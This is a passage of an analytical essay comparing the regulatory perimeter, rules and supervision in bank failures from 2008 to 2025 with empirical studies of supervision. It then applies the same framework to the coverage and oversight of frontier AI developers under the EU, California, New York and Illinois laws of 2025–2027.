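The same years produced new evidence for the perimeter explanation. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, large investors withdrew about 30% of their money from the money market funds that bought private debt. The Federal Reserve set up an emergency lending facility for these funds, as it had in 2008. The SEC already regulated them, so the perimeter covered the right firms, but a rule the SEC wrote in 2014 to prevent such runs probably made this one worse. The rule let a fund charge a fee or suspend withdrawals once its liquid assets fell below 30% of the total, which gave investors a reason to leave before that happened. The SEC removed that trigger in 2023.

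Archegos was further outside the regulatory perimeter because it managed only the fortune of one trader, Bill Hwang, and American law did not require such family firms to register with the SEC as investment advisers. Archegos used total return swaps, in which a bank typically buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client. If the client posts collateral of 10 on shares worth 100, and the shares fall by 30 and the client cannot pay, the bank loses 20. Archegos had similar swaps with several banks, and none of them could see its total position. When it defaulted in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Registration might have given officials a better view of the whole position. But the banks had decided how much collateral to accept, and their supervisors could have challenged those decisions without any power over Archegos.

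By September 2022, many British pension funds had borrowed against government bonds to buy more of them, often through specialised funds based in Ireland and Luxembourg. When the British government's tax plans sent bond yields up sharply, lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, much as rising haircuts had forced sales in 2008. The Bank of England intervened by buying £19.3 billion of bonds. Britain regulated its pension schemes, but no rule on borrowing ensured that these funds could survive such a rise in yields. This is probably the best recent example of a real regulatory gap, although officials already knew about the funds.

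Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, are now the main worry. Their investors usually cannot withdraw at short notice, so a run is less likely than at a bank or a money market fund. But losses could stay hidden and then reach the banks and insurers that finance the funds. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund warned about banks' growing exposure to such lenders, and in December the Bank of England began an exercise to test how private credit and private equity would cope with a severe shock. Tarullo writes that the risks from all non-bank finance are "arguably already as great" as those from banks.

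### Tarullo's case that supervision is unreliable

Tarullo supports strict supervision but argues that it will sometimes fail, even when the officials in charge want it to work.

In normal years, hardly anyone outside the agencies asks for tougher supervision, because borrowers want loans and insured depositors feel safe. When the banking agencies proposed guidance in January 2006 to restrain lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. Over 500 banks failed in the following years, many with heavy losses on such loans.

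Supervisory work has also grown faster than the staff. The combined assets of the five largest American bank groups rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation, while the number of OCC examiners grew by about 27%. A modern bank's derivatives are much harder to check than a file of loans.

Outsiders also can't easily tell when supervision is too weak. A bank that thinks an examiner is too strict can complain to the examiner's superiors or to Congress, but if an examiner misses a flaw in a risk model, the flaw may go unnoticed until the next shock, perhaps years later.

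Tarullo points out that well-meaning leaders issue lists of priorities because they cannot watch every examiner. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, but one who pursues an unlisted problem has less time for the list and may get no support. Supervisors told Tarullo that a bank's failure seemed remote, but that ignoring their superiors' priorities would hurt their careers immediately. Stricter leaders may therefore lengthen the list, leaving examiners less time to find unexpected dangers. Working through the list also leads examiners to bother banks about trivial matters.

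He is less convinced by the common theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there, since banks have good reason to hire the most rigorous examiners.

SVB fits this account quite well. The bank began moving its bonds into the held-to-maturity category in 2014, while Tarullo was on the Federal Reserve's board, so the warning signs date back to a period when senior officials wanted strict supervision. But Tarullo admits that the evidence has limits. Detailed public reports cover banks that failed, not banks that good examiners saved, and decisions look worse in hindsight.

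Tarullo does not want to replace supervision with much tougher rules, because such rules would cut lending or drive it to firms outside banking, which is Goodhart's boundary problem. He thinks smaller reforms would help only a little. His most hopeful suggestion, which he calls speculative, is for AI models to search banks' data for dangers and for supervisors to report what they did about each one. Officials would still have to act on the results, and nobody followed up when an existing Federal Reserve model indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB.

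### American supervision in 2026

Since 2025 American agencies have been cutting back the kind of supervision that Tarullo already considered unreliable. The Federal Reserve announced in October 2025 that it would cut its bank supervision staff by 30%, and the OCC has also lost staff. That month the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting the term "unsafe or unsound" mainly to practices likely to materially harm a bank's finances. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring special approval for reviews that compare the same practice across several banks.

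The new leaders say examiners have spent too much time on procedures and paperwork. The SVB case partly supports this, since examiners studied how the bank managed liquidity while its actual liquidity got worse. But the Federal Reserve also changed its rating system in November 2025 so that a large bank can count as "well managed" despite deficient governance, provided its capital and liquidity ratings are satisfactory. SVB's parent company had that combination of ratings in August 2022, so it would have counted as "well managed" under the new system.

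Some of the rules may become stricter. In March 2026 the agencies published a capital proposal that would change the provision that lets most banks ignore price falls on bonds they have not committed to hold to maturity. But Tarullo describes the overall proposal as considerably friendlier to banks than the agencies' 2023 proposal.

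## Comparing the cases, and what studies of many banks add

The table compares the cases on the four questions about legal power, knowledge, rules and discretion. The answers cover the period before each firm's collapse or rescue, when a change could still have helped.

| Case | Legal power over the activity | Knowledge of the risk | Did the rules allow it? | Discretion used in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
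| Bear Stearns and Lehman | Partial, resting on the firms' consent | Yes, for mortgages and leverage | Yes | Not at Bear; at Lehman, mainly on cash |
| AIG | Narrow power over the group, none over the swaps | Knew of the swaps, missed the danger in the collateral terms | Yes | Recommendations only |
| Conduits | Full power over banks' guarantees, none over conduits | Partial | Yes | Little sign of it |
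| Citigroup | Yes, divided among agencies | Knew of weak controls, not of the size of the exposure | Yes | Mostly not |
| UBS | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Northern Rock | Yes | Available in published accounts | Yes | No |
| SVB | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but it broke a liquidity rule in 2022 | Too late |
| Credit Suisse | Yes, but no power to fine | Yes | Mostly | Often, without success |

The cases differ least on the question of rules. Every firm that got into trouble in 2007 or 2008 had largely followed the rules, which fits the consensus Tarullo reports that inadequate rules were the main regulatory fault. Only AIG's swaps and the conduits themselves were completely outside the authorities' power, and in both cases the authorities supervised a firm that backed the swaps or conduits.

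### If only one thing had been different

If Congress had put every large financial firm under the capital rules and examiners that banks had in 2004, and had changed nothing else, Bear Stearns would have gained the most. Its lenders might not have run from a firm that could borrow directly from the Federal Reserve. Lehman could have borrowed there too, but it was also short of capital, and the bank rules would not have measured its capital more strictly. AIG would have needed some capital for its swaps, though perhaps too little to deter it from selling them. Conduits holding AAA securities could still have made money. Citigroup, UBS and Northern Rock would have carried on much as before, although the market freeze of August 2007 might have been milder. A wider perimeter would not have helped SVB, and at Credit Suisse it might at most have reduced the loss on Archegos.

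Stricter rules alone would have made a difference in more of the cases. A cap on total assets relative to capital would probably have made UBS's trade unprofitable, and a six-month liquidity requirement would have forced Northern Rock to fund itself differently. Full capital requirements for guarantees would have discouraged the creation of many conduits and made Citigroup's promises to them more expensive. If SVB had been required to deduct all its bond losses from its capital, the shortfall would have shown up in 2022. Stricter rules are less likely to have helped Credit Suisse, since its customers left while it still met its requirements.

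But stricter bank rules would have bound Bear and Lehman only while they chose to stay in the SEC's voluntary programme. Such rules might even have made AIG more dangerous. If a bank had needed $80 million of capital for a $1 billion super-senior tranche instead of $16 million, it would have had more reason to buy protection from AIG, which needed no capital to sell it. This is the boundary problem again, and it means a stricter rule for banks can require a wider perimeter to work.

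Better supervision alone would have had a fair chance of working at Citigroup, UBS and Northern Rock, where officials had legal power and could have asked about the danger a year or more in advance. It might also have helped at Bear Stearns and AIG, although neither the SEC nor the OTS could be sure of enforcing a demand. SVB's examiners needed only to enforce a rule the bank had already broken. Examiners could have restrained the most extreme conduit sponsors, but they could hardly have restrained the whole conduit business. At Credit Suisse, the supervisor made hundreds of demands and the bank still collapsed.

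This comparison makes supervision look more promising than it is, because it suggests that supervision could have helped in almost every case. "Better supervision" in these examples means an official who asked the one question that turned out to matter, and with hindsight there is nearly always such a question. The effect of a capital rule, by contrast, can be calculated from a balance sheet.

The choice of cases adds to the problem, because all of these firms failed or came close. Imagine 100 banks, 20 of which would fail if left alone. Examiners notice the danger at 15 of them and make them reduce their risks, and the other five fail. A study of only those five would find that supervision went wrong every time, although it prevented 15 of the 20 potential failures. Judgments about the perimeter have the same problem, because a list of disasters leaves out the unregulated firms that came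 through the crisis safely. Case studies can show how supervision fails but not how often, so the next step is to include banks that survived.

### Large banks around the world

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, asked why some large banks did so much worse than others. They compared each bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008 with the bank's condition and its country's regulation before the crisis. A presentation by Stulz (2012), *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, gives the sample as 164 banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets.

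Banks with more capital and more deposits did better, and those that relied on short-term market funding did worse. Differences in national regulation were generally unrelated to performance, except that large banks did better and cut their lending less in countries with tighter restrictions on what banks could do.

That exception is hard to interpret. In their 2012 summary of the work, *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz report no evidence that the restricted banks were less risky before the crisis. The restrictions may have kept them out of businesses that then did unexpectedly badly. If so, the result owes more to luck than to regulators' foresight. But it also suggests an advantage of simple restrictions, which can work even when neither the bank nor the supervisor understands the danger.

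An earlier version, Beltratti and Stulz's *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (2009), reached different conclusions. They studied 98 banks in 20 countries and found better returns where supervisors were more independent and oversight of capital was stronger, but worse returns where supervisors had more power. They suggested that powerful supervisors might have made banks raise capital during the crisis, at their shareholders' expense. People who cite the work do not always mean the same version, but the published paper's conclusion that regulation was mostly unrelated to performance is the one to rely on.

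Even so, the suggestion about powerful supervisors shows a weakness in using share returns, which measure how shareholders fared, not whether a bank was safe or what it cost the public. A bank that had to sell new shares at a low price in 2008 could be much safer as a result and still have one of the worst returns in the sample.

The measure of regulation is also limited. It comes from surveys of the law and includes an index of the supervisor's formal powers, such as the power to demand information from a bank's auditors or force the bank to reorganise. Beltratti and Stulz warn that active and passive regulators with the same powers may have affected banks very differently. Citigroup's supervisors, for example, would have scored well on this index even though they used their powers poorly.

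More basically, comparing countries can reveal only the effects of things that differ between them. Most of these banks' home countries based their capital rules on the Basel standards. If those standards treated AAA mortgage securities too leniently, they could have weakened banks almost everywhere without producing any correlation between national regulation and performance. So the published result is evidence that national differences in strictness don't explain much, but it doesn't show that the rules countries shared were adequate.

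### Different results under the same supervisor

Stulz suggests comparing similar firms, such as UBS with Credit Suisse, Merrill Lynch with Goldman Sachs, or Royal Bank of Scotland with Barclays. The two firms in each pair had the same main supervisor before the crisis, but one did far worse. The Federal Reserve and the OCC oversaw Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase and their main banks, yet at the end of 2006 highly rated securitisation tranches made up 5.68% of Citigroup's assets, 1.88% of Bank of America's and 0.69% of JPMorgan Chase's. The share at the median American bank in the research was 0.2%.

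Both firms in each pair faced the same perimeter and the same rules, so these cannot explain such gaps. Much of the difference must come from decisions by the firms' own managers. Weak regulation therefore allowed these losses but did not make them inevitable. That does not excuse the authorities, whose job is to restrain the firms that take the most risk, not the average firm.

The pattern was also somewhat predictable. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and Stulz found that the large banks whose shares fell most in the financial crisis of 1998 tended to fall most again a decade later. Each percentage point of lower return in 1998 predicted a return about one percentage point lower in the later crisis. The banks that did badly both times had fragile funding. Supervisors could have used that record to decide which banks to question first, without knowing what would set off the next crisis.

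### Does more supervisory power help?

Barth, Caprio and Levine (2014), in *Misdiagnosis*, argue that authorities saw several risks growing and did not act. They reject much of the official account of the crisis, and see little or no evidence that regulatory gaps, poor coordination or a lack of powers were decisive. They note that American regulators had had a coordinating council since 1979. In their view, the main elements of the Dodd-Frank Act would have made little difference even if Congress had passed them ten years earlier.

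Their earlier comparisons of countries, published in 2006, give some support to their doubts about official power. In those comparisons, neither stronger supervisory powers nor stricter capital requirements significantly changed the probability of a banking crisis. Other economists have argued the opposite. Such comparisons are difficult because countries may give their supervisors more power after a crisis or in response to existing trouble at their banks.

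The World Bank's *Bank Regulation and Supervision* describes a later survey of 143 jurisdictions. The bank's economists found that countries with a banking crisis in 2007–2009 tended to define capital less strictly, let banks do more kinds of business and give them more discretion in calculating their capital requirements. Their regulators were also less able to force a troubled bank to act, for example by raising new capital. These findings are more favourable to regulation than those of Barth and colleagues or Beltratti and Stulz. But the economists compared one characteristic at a time and caution that the comparison does not establish causes. Many countries with tight restrictions may have escaped a crisis because their banks had few links to the American market.

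Barth and colleagues add an argument against widening the perimeter. When officials take responsibility for more firms, private investors have less reason to watch those firms themselves, especially if they expect a rescue. The risk is real, but the minimal haircuts on risky collateral and the easy terms that AIG's customers accepted suggest that investors had not watched very carefully before the crisis either, so leaving a firm outside the perimeter does not guarantee that anyone else will supervise it.

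### The dissenters' international comparison

Three of the four Republicans on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, wrote a joint dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They object that the majority largely ignored the rest of the world. Banks also failed or needed rescue in Britain, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Spain, Switzerland and several other countries, some of which had stricter regulation than the United States. The dissenters ask how Alan Greenspan's belief in deregulation could have caused regulators to fail across Europe, or how the legal structure of American investment banks could explain what German banks bought.

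They agree that the SEC's voluntary programme failed and that this contributed to the investment banks' collapse. But they rank it well below causes common to firms of every type, such as concentrated bets on housing, too little capital and too much short-term borrowing. They point to Wachovia, a large American bank that was fully inside the perimeter, supervised by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC. It still suffered a run in 2008 and nearly failed. In Britain, Ireland and Spain, regulated lenders rather than shadow banks made the bad loans.

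The argument works well against explanations that depend on something uniquely American. If the perimeter around investment banks had been the main problem, countries without large independent investment banks should have done much better than they did. Northern Rock supports the dissenters' case because it failed with almost no subprime lending and no American regulator involved.

It works less well as a defence of regulation in general, because national banking systems were not independent of one another. UBS and IKB lost money on American mortgages and American corporate loans, so weak American lending standards could have caused their losses even though their supervisors were Swiss and German. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks did worse if their country's banking system was more exposed to the United States. They also found that banks from countries with current account surpluses did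 better, which gives some support to the dissenters' view that international capital flows mattered.

Countries also shared some regulatory faults, such as the lack of a Basel minimum for liquidity and the lenient treatment of guarantees to conduits. The dissenters accept this, and say the international comparison makes inadequate international capital and liquidity standards more important and the differences between American commercial and investment banks less important. Their argument therefore weakens the perimeter explanation more than it weakens the case against the rules.

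Stricter rules can also have little effect, as Switzerland's extra capital requirement barely affected UBS's super-senior tranches. Spain's rule on conduits probably did keep its banks out of one dangerous business, although many later got into trouble in another. Comparing countries only by whether their banks failed would miss both facts.

The dissenters also have the same selection problem as the case studies, because they list only countries where banks got into trouble. Testing whether regulation mattered also requires countries where banks avoided trouble.

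### Canada

Canada is the usual example. None of its banks failed in the crisis or took capital from the government, although it trades heavily with the United States and its banks do a lot of business there. Supporters of almost every explanation can find some evidence for it in Canada.

Those who stress the perimeter can point out that Canada's big banks had bought most of the large investment dealers in the late 1980s, so the main Canadian equivalents of Bear Stearns and Lehman were inside bank groups and under the banks' federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. Those who stress rules can point to a cap on leverage, which generally held a bank's total assets to about 20 times its capital. Northern Rock's ratio was almost three times that, though the two measures define capital differently. Canadian law also required insurance on mortgages that were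 large relative to the value of the home. Those who stress supervision can say that a single agency supervised a handful of big banks and knew them well.

Canadian banks also did well for reasons that have little to do with the quality of regulation. A few large banks dominated the market and faced less pressure to win business by making risky loans. They had many branches and relied heavily on household deposits, which fits Beltratti and Stulz's findings about which banks did well. Canadian house prices dipped and soon recovered, so the mortgages the banks held never went through a fall in prices like the American one. The government also bought tens of billions of dollars of insured mortgages from the banks, which gave them cash without counting as a rescue.

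Canada also had failures outside its banks. In August 2007 investors stopped buying about C$32 billion of asset-backed commercial paper from vehicles that non-bank firms had set up. Many of the banks that had promised to support the paper had agreed to do so only in a general market disruption, and they refused to pay. Investors had to exchange their paper for long-term notes. Canada's regulatory perimeter therefore had a gap too, but narrower guarantees kept most of the problem from coming back to the banks. Not all the banks were careful, either. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce lost billions of dollars on American mortgage securities and had to raise new capital from private investors in January 2008.

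Canada differed in all these ways at once, so it is impossible to tell from its case alone which difference mattered most. Its case is better evidence against the view that any modern banking system would have succumbed to the crisis. Canada's leverage cap is plausibly part of the explanation, because the same kind of limit would have stopped UBS's trade, but that argument rests mainly on the arithmetic of the trade rather than on Canada's record.

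### Comparing similar banks with more and less supervision

Examiners spend more time on banks they already worry about, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would be misleading and could make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* by using the twelve districts of the Federal Reserve.

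In each district, supervisors spend more hours on the largest local banks, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. So if two similar banks each have $20 billion of assets, the one in a district with few big banks gets more attention than the one in a district with many larger banks. If the two are otherwise alike, the difference in supervision may explain a difference in how much risk they take.

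Hirtle and colleagues matched banks in this way. Banks that got more supervisory attention made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. In an earlier summary, Hirtle and colleagues (2016) noted that shareholders did give up some return in exchange for the lower risk. The comparison is of little use for judging Citigroup, since hardly any bank of its size was small for its district. It also measures supervision by hours worked, and examiners worked many hours at Citigroup.

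A relocation in the 1980s gives an even clearer comparison. The office that supervised savings institutions in a large southern region had to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff quit rather than move. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of 48 employees left and that the two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions. Rehiring was slow, and in 1986 the national regulator sent in 250 people from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations.

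Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared these institutions with institutions elsewhere. After the examiners left, the affected institutions grew faster, made riskier loans and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions. In an earlier draft (2017), they stress that institutions in other districts followed identical regulations, and that the extra risk-taking stopped once the outside examiners arrived.

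The main objection is that something else may have gone wrong in the region at the same time. Manela (2018), discussing *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, pointed out that a weak economy can both raise risk and reduce supervision. In this case, though, the staff left because of the relocation. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) also found none of these patterns at similar institutions with a different supervisor, so a local slump is unlikely to explain them all.

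This is probably the best evidence that supervision matters in its own right, because the perimeter and the rules stayed the same while most of the examiners left. But its relevance to 2008 is limited, because it shows what happens when two people try to cover almost 500 institutions, not what Citigroup's 50 resident examiners would have achieved if they had been more determined.

### Tougher examiners and more failures

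State and federal officials often take turns examining American banks with state charters. Sumit Agarwal and co-authors (2014) compared the ratings that the two kinds of official gave the same bank and found that federal officials were systematically harsher. Both used the same rating system, so some of the difference must come from the officials themselves. Two supervised banks with the same legal obligations can therefore face quite different demands.

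*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the rotation to study the effects of tougher supervision during the crisis. Suppose two similar banks were on the schedule when Lehman failed. A state official had led the last examination of one, so federal officials were likely to lead its next. The reverse was true of the other bank. Which bank faced the tougher federal officials early in the crisis was therefore close to random.

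Banks that got the tougher officials recognised more losses and paid out less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, when the average failure rate in the sample was 3.4%. This was because the tougher officials made banks admit losses that other banks could hide, and closed failing banks about a year sooner, not because they ruined healthy banks. When those banks failed, the loss to the deposit insurance fund was lower by around 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of about 23%. The drawback was that the banks lent less during the crisis, even in categories of loan that had performed relatively well.

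A high number of failures can therefore be a sign of strict supervision, which is another reason not to judge supervisors by failures alone. The study covers state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which the authorities could close without fearing for the whole financial system. At Citigroup, officials would have had to weigh stricter recognition of losses against the risk of starting a panic.

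The same research shows that supervisors tend to notice trouble late. Examiners rate banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). In the last year before a bank failed, 70% of ratings were a 5 and only 7% were a 1 or 2. But over the last five years before failure, 52% were a 1 or 2. Correia and colleagues found that at longer horizons, simple figures from banks' accounts predicted failure better than the examiners' ratings did. The final-year ratings also overstate how well examiners predict failure, because officials themselves decide when to close most failing banks and give those banks poor ratings first.

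There is some evidence that stricter supervision need not reduce lending in normal times. Dodd-Frank abolished the OTS, which had supervised AIG, and other agencies took over supervising the savings banks that the OTS had overseen. Granja and Leuz found in *The Death of a Regulator* that supervision of those banks became stricter and that their lending to small businesses rose by about 10% on average. The increase was concentrated in well-capitalised banks, especially those that had changed how they were run. The new supervisors seem to have made some banks better run as well as more cautious.

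Economists at the Federal Reserve, which itself supervises banks, wrote or co-wrote the studies of supervisory attention, the Dallas move and the rotating examinations. Two of the studies appeared in leading journals, and the research on the crisis also reports drawbacks of supervision. But some of the data are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily repeat all of the work.

### How far the explanations come apart

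The studies of many banks provide good evidence that supervision reduces risk and limits losses at small and medium-sized lenders. They offer much weaker evidence on whether it can control the largest firms, and the case studies of those firms are mostly discouraging. They barely test the perimeter explanation, because their samples consist of banks and savings institutions. Beltratti and Stulz's first draft, for example, concentrated on deposit-taking banks and left out firms with few loans or deposits. Barth and colleagues find little evidence that regulatory gaps mattered, perhaps partly because few researchers have been able to compare similar firms inside and outside the perimeter.

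The best evidence for the perimeter explanation still comes from the details of particular cases. That evidence is fairly strong on why the panic spread so fast in 2008, when investment banks and money market funds had no reliable protection against runs. It explains less about Citigroup, UBS and Northern Rock, whose fragility had more to do with lenient rules and supervisors who did not look beyond them. No study divides the total damage between these causes, so any percentages would be guesswork.

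The causes also depended on one another. A capital rule works only if someone checks the capital. In the failing American banks that Correia and colleagues studied, the ratio of equity to assets fell by about 9 percentage points over the last five years, and about 4 of those points appeared when banks revised figures they had already submitted. Banks made such revisions much more often around examinations. If legislators had extended capital rules to more firms without sending in examiners, some of those firms could have gone on reporting capital they no longer had. Examiners also need a legal right to see the books, and they have a stronger case when a bank has broken a rule than when they can rely only on their own judgement.

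## Which AI developers the law covers, and where the serious incidents of 2026 occurred

Laws on artificial intelligence also have a regulatory perimeter, based mainly on how much computation a developer used to train a model and, in the United States, on the developer's revenue. A developer inside the perimeter has legal duties but may not have a supervisor like a bank's. The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened at companies the law already covered, but where nobody had a bank examiner's access and authority.

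### Drawing the line by computation

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set it at 10^26. Engineers estimate the number of operations used to train a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The models in this table are hypothetical.

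| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU line? | Above the California and New York line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could stay below the threshold and still build a model as capable as those above it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model powerful enough.

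### What the four laws require

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold carries "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). These duties began to apply in August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

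California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model, whereas the EU has developers disclose similar information to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

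New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York copied much of California's law but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and gave a new state office the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither New York nor California requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

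| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Without undue delay | Officials may demand documents and evaluate models |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No regular inspection or audit |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | New office with power to write rules |
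| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Reports required | Annual independent audit |

An earlier draft of California's law was stricter. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. Congress had similarly raised an asset threshold for banks in 2018, when regional banks lobbied for the change.

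Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only about five to eight companies meet California's threshold, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no existing model reaches 10^26 operations. These statements are unlikely to both be right, since the law applies only to companies that have at least begun training such a model. The list of companies is more plausible than the claim about the models.

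### Who and what the laws leave out

Under California's SB 53, a start-up with revenue of $100 million could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and would have to do little more than publish a report on the model and notify the state of any critical incident. It would not have to publish a safety framework. If its model stayed below that threshold, the law would not apply.

Most companies that modify other developers' models also fall outside the EU's duties. Under Commission guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than about a third of the computation used to create the original. For the 200-billion-parameter model in the table, that threshold would be 8 × 10^24 operations. Weakening a model's safeguards through further training takes far less computation.

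A contractor that tests a model for a developer has neither trained the model nor put it on the market, so these laws do not treat the contractor as a developer either. The developer keeps its own duties, but officials who wanted to know how the contractor ran the test might have to ask the developer.

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission has sent questions to both Chinese and American companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Act does not apply to a company that offers nothing there. An American state would also struggle to enforce a reporting duty against a developer with no business in the United States.

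The most important gap in coverage is research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes this work. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble likewise excludes models used before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company uses internally for ordinary work before selling it. California goes further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries of those assessments to the state.

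A federal agency supervised AIG as a group, but no law regulated its swaps. Similarly, a law can cover an AI developer as a company while arguably leaving out one of its most dangerous activities.

### Officials with powers but few people

The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, comes closest to a supervisor. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and interview a company's staff. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, reports that the office can also order a company to restrict or recall a model if it has a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

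The AI Office unit responsible for the most advanced models is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect, and tportal put the number at 37. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

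Virkkunen said the office's safety questions went to about ten companies, so it had roughly four officials for each. The SEC's programme for investment banks had five per firm, and the OCC had 50 at Citibank. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, an advocacy group, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Citigroup's record is a reason not to expect too much from larger staffs, but four people per company leave little room for routine inspection.

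So far the office has supervised mainly by letter. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The safety requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had and which had affected Europe.

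The office can fine a company for a misleading answer to these requests and can follow up an inadequate one with its own evaluation. But officials still have to recognise that an answer is inadequate, which the Swiss supervisor failed to do with UBS. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results for itself.

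The American states provide for less supervision. California collects incident reports through its emergency services office and leaves penalties to the attorney general. New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and succeeded the insurance department that Dinallo ran during AIG's rescue. Large developers will have to file a statement with the department and contribute to its costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The department can draw on its experience of supervision, but the law mainly requires disclosures, and the office had yet to start work under it in 2026.

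Illinois's auditors will be the first outsiders that an American law requires these companies to let in. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they will check whether a company follows its own published standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, since requiring stronger standards is the job of a supervisor rather than an auditor.

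### Evaluators and auditors by invitation

In September 2026, two AI companies offered something closer to resident examiners. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Evaluators inside a company could see tests and internal models that a regulator in Brussels learns about by letter, and they might notice problems before anyone outside is harmed.

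Embedded evaluators' authority would come from the company's promise, however. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency has enforcement powers. An embedded evaluator may depend on the company for access and can lose it. Even the New York Fed's examiners became too deferential to the banks, and evaluators without legal powers would have more reason to defer to the company.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The SEC's programme for investment banks was also voluntary, but firms had something to lose by leaving it. A company that abandoned the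 accord would face mainly political pressure and bad publicity.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

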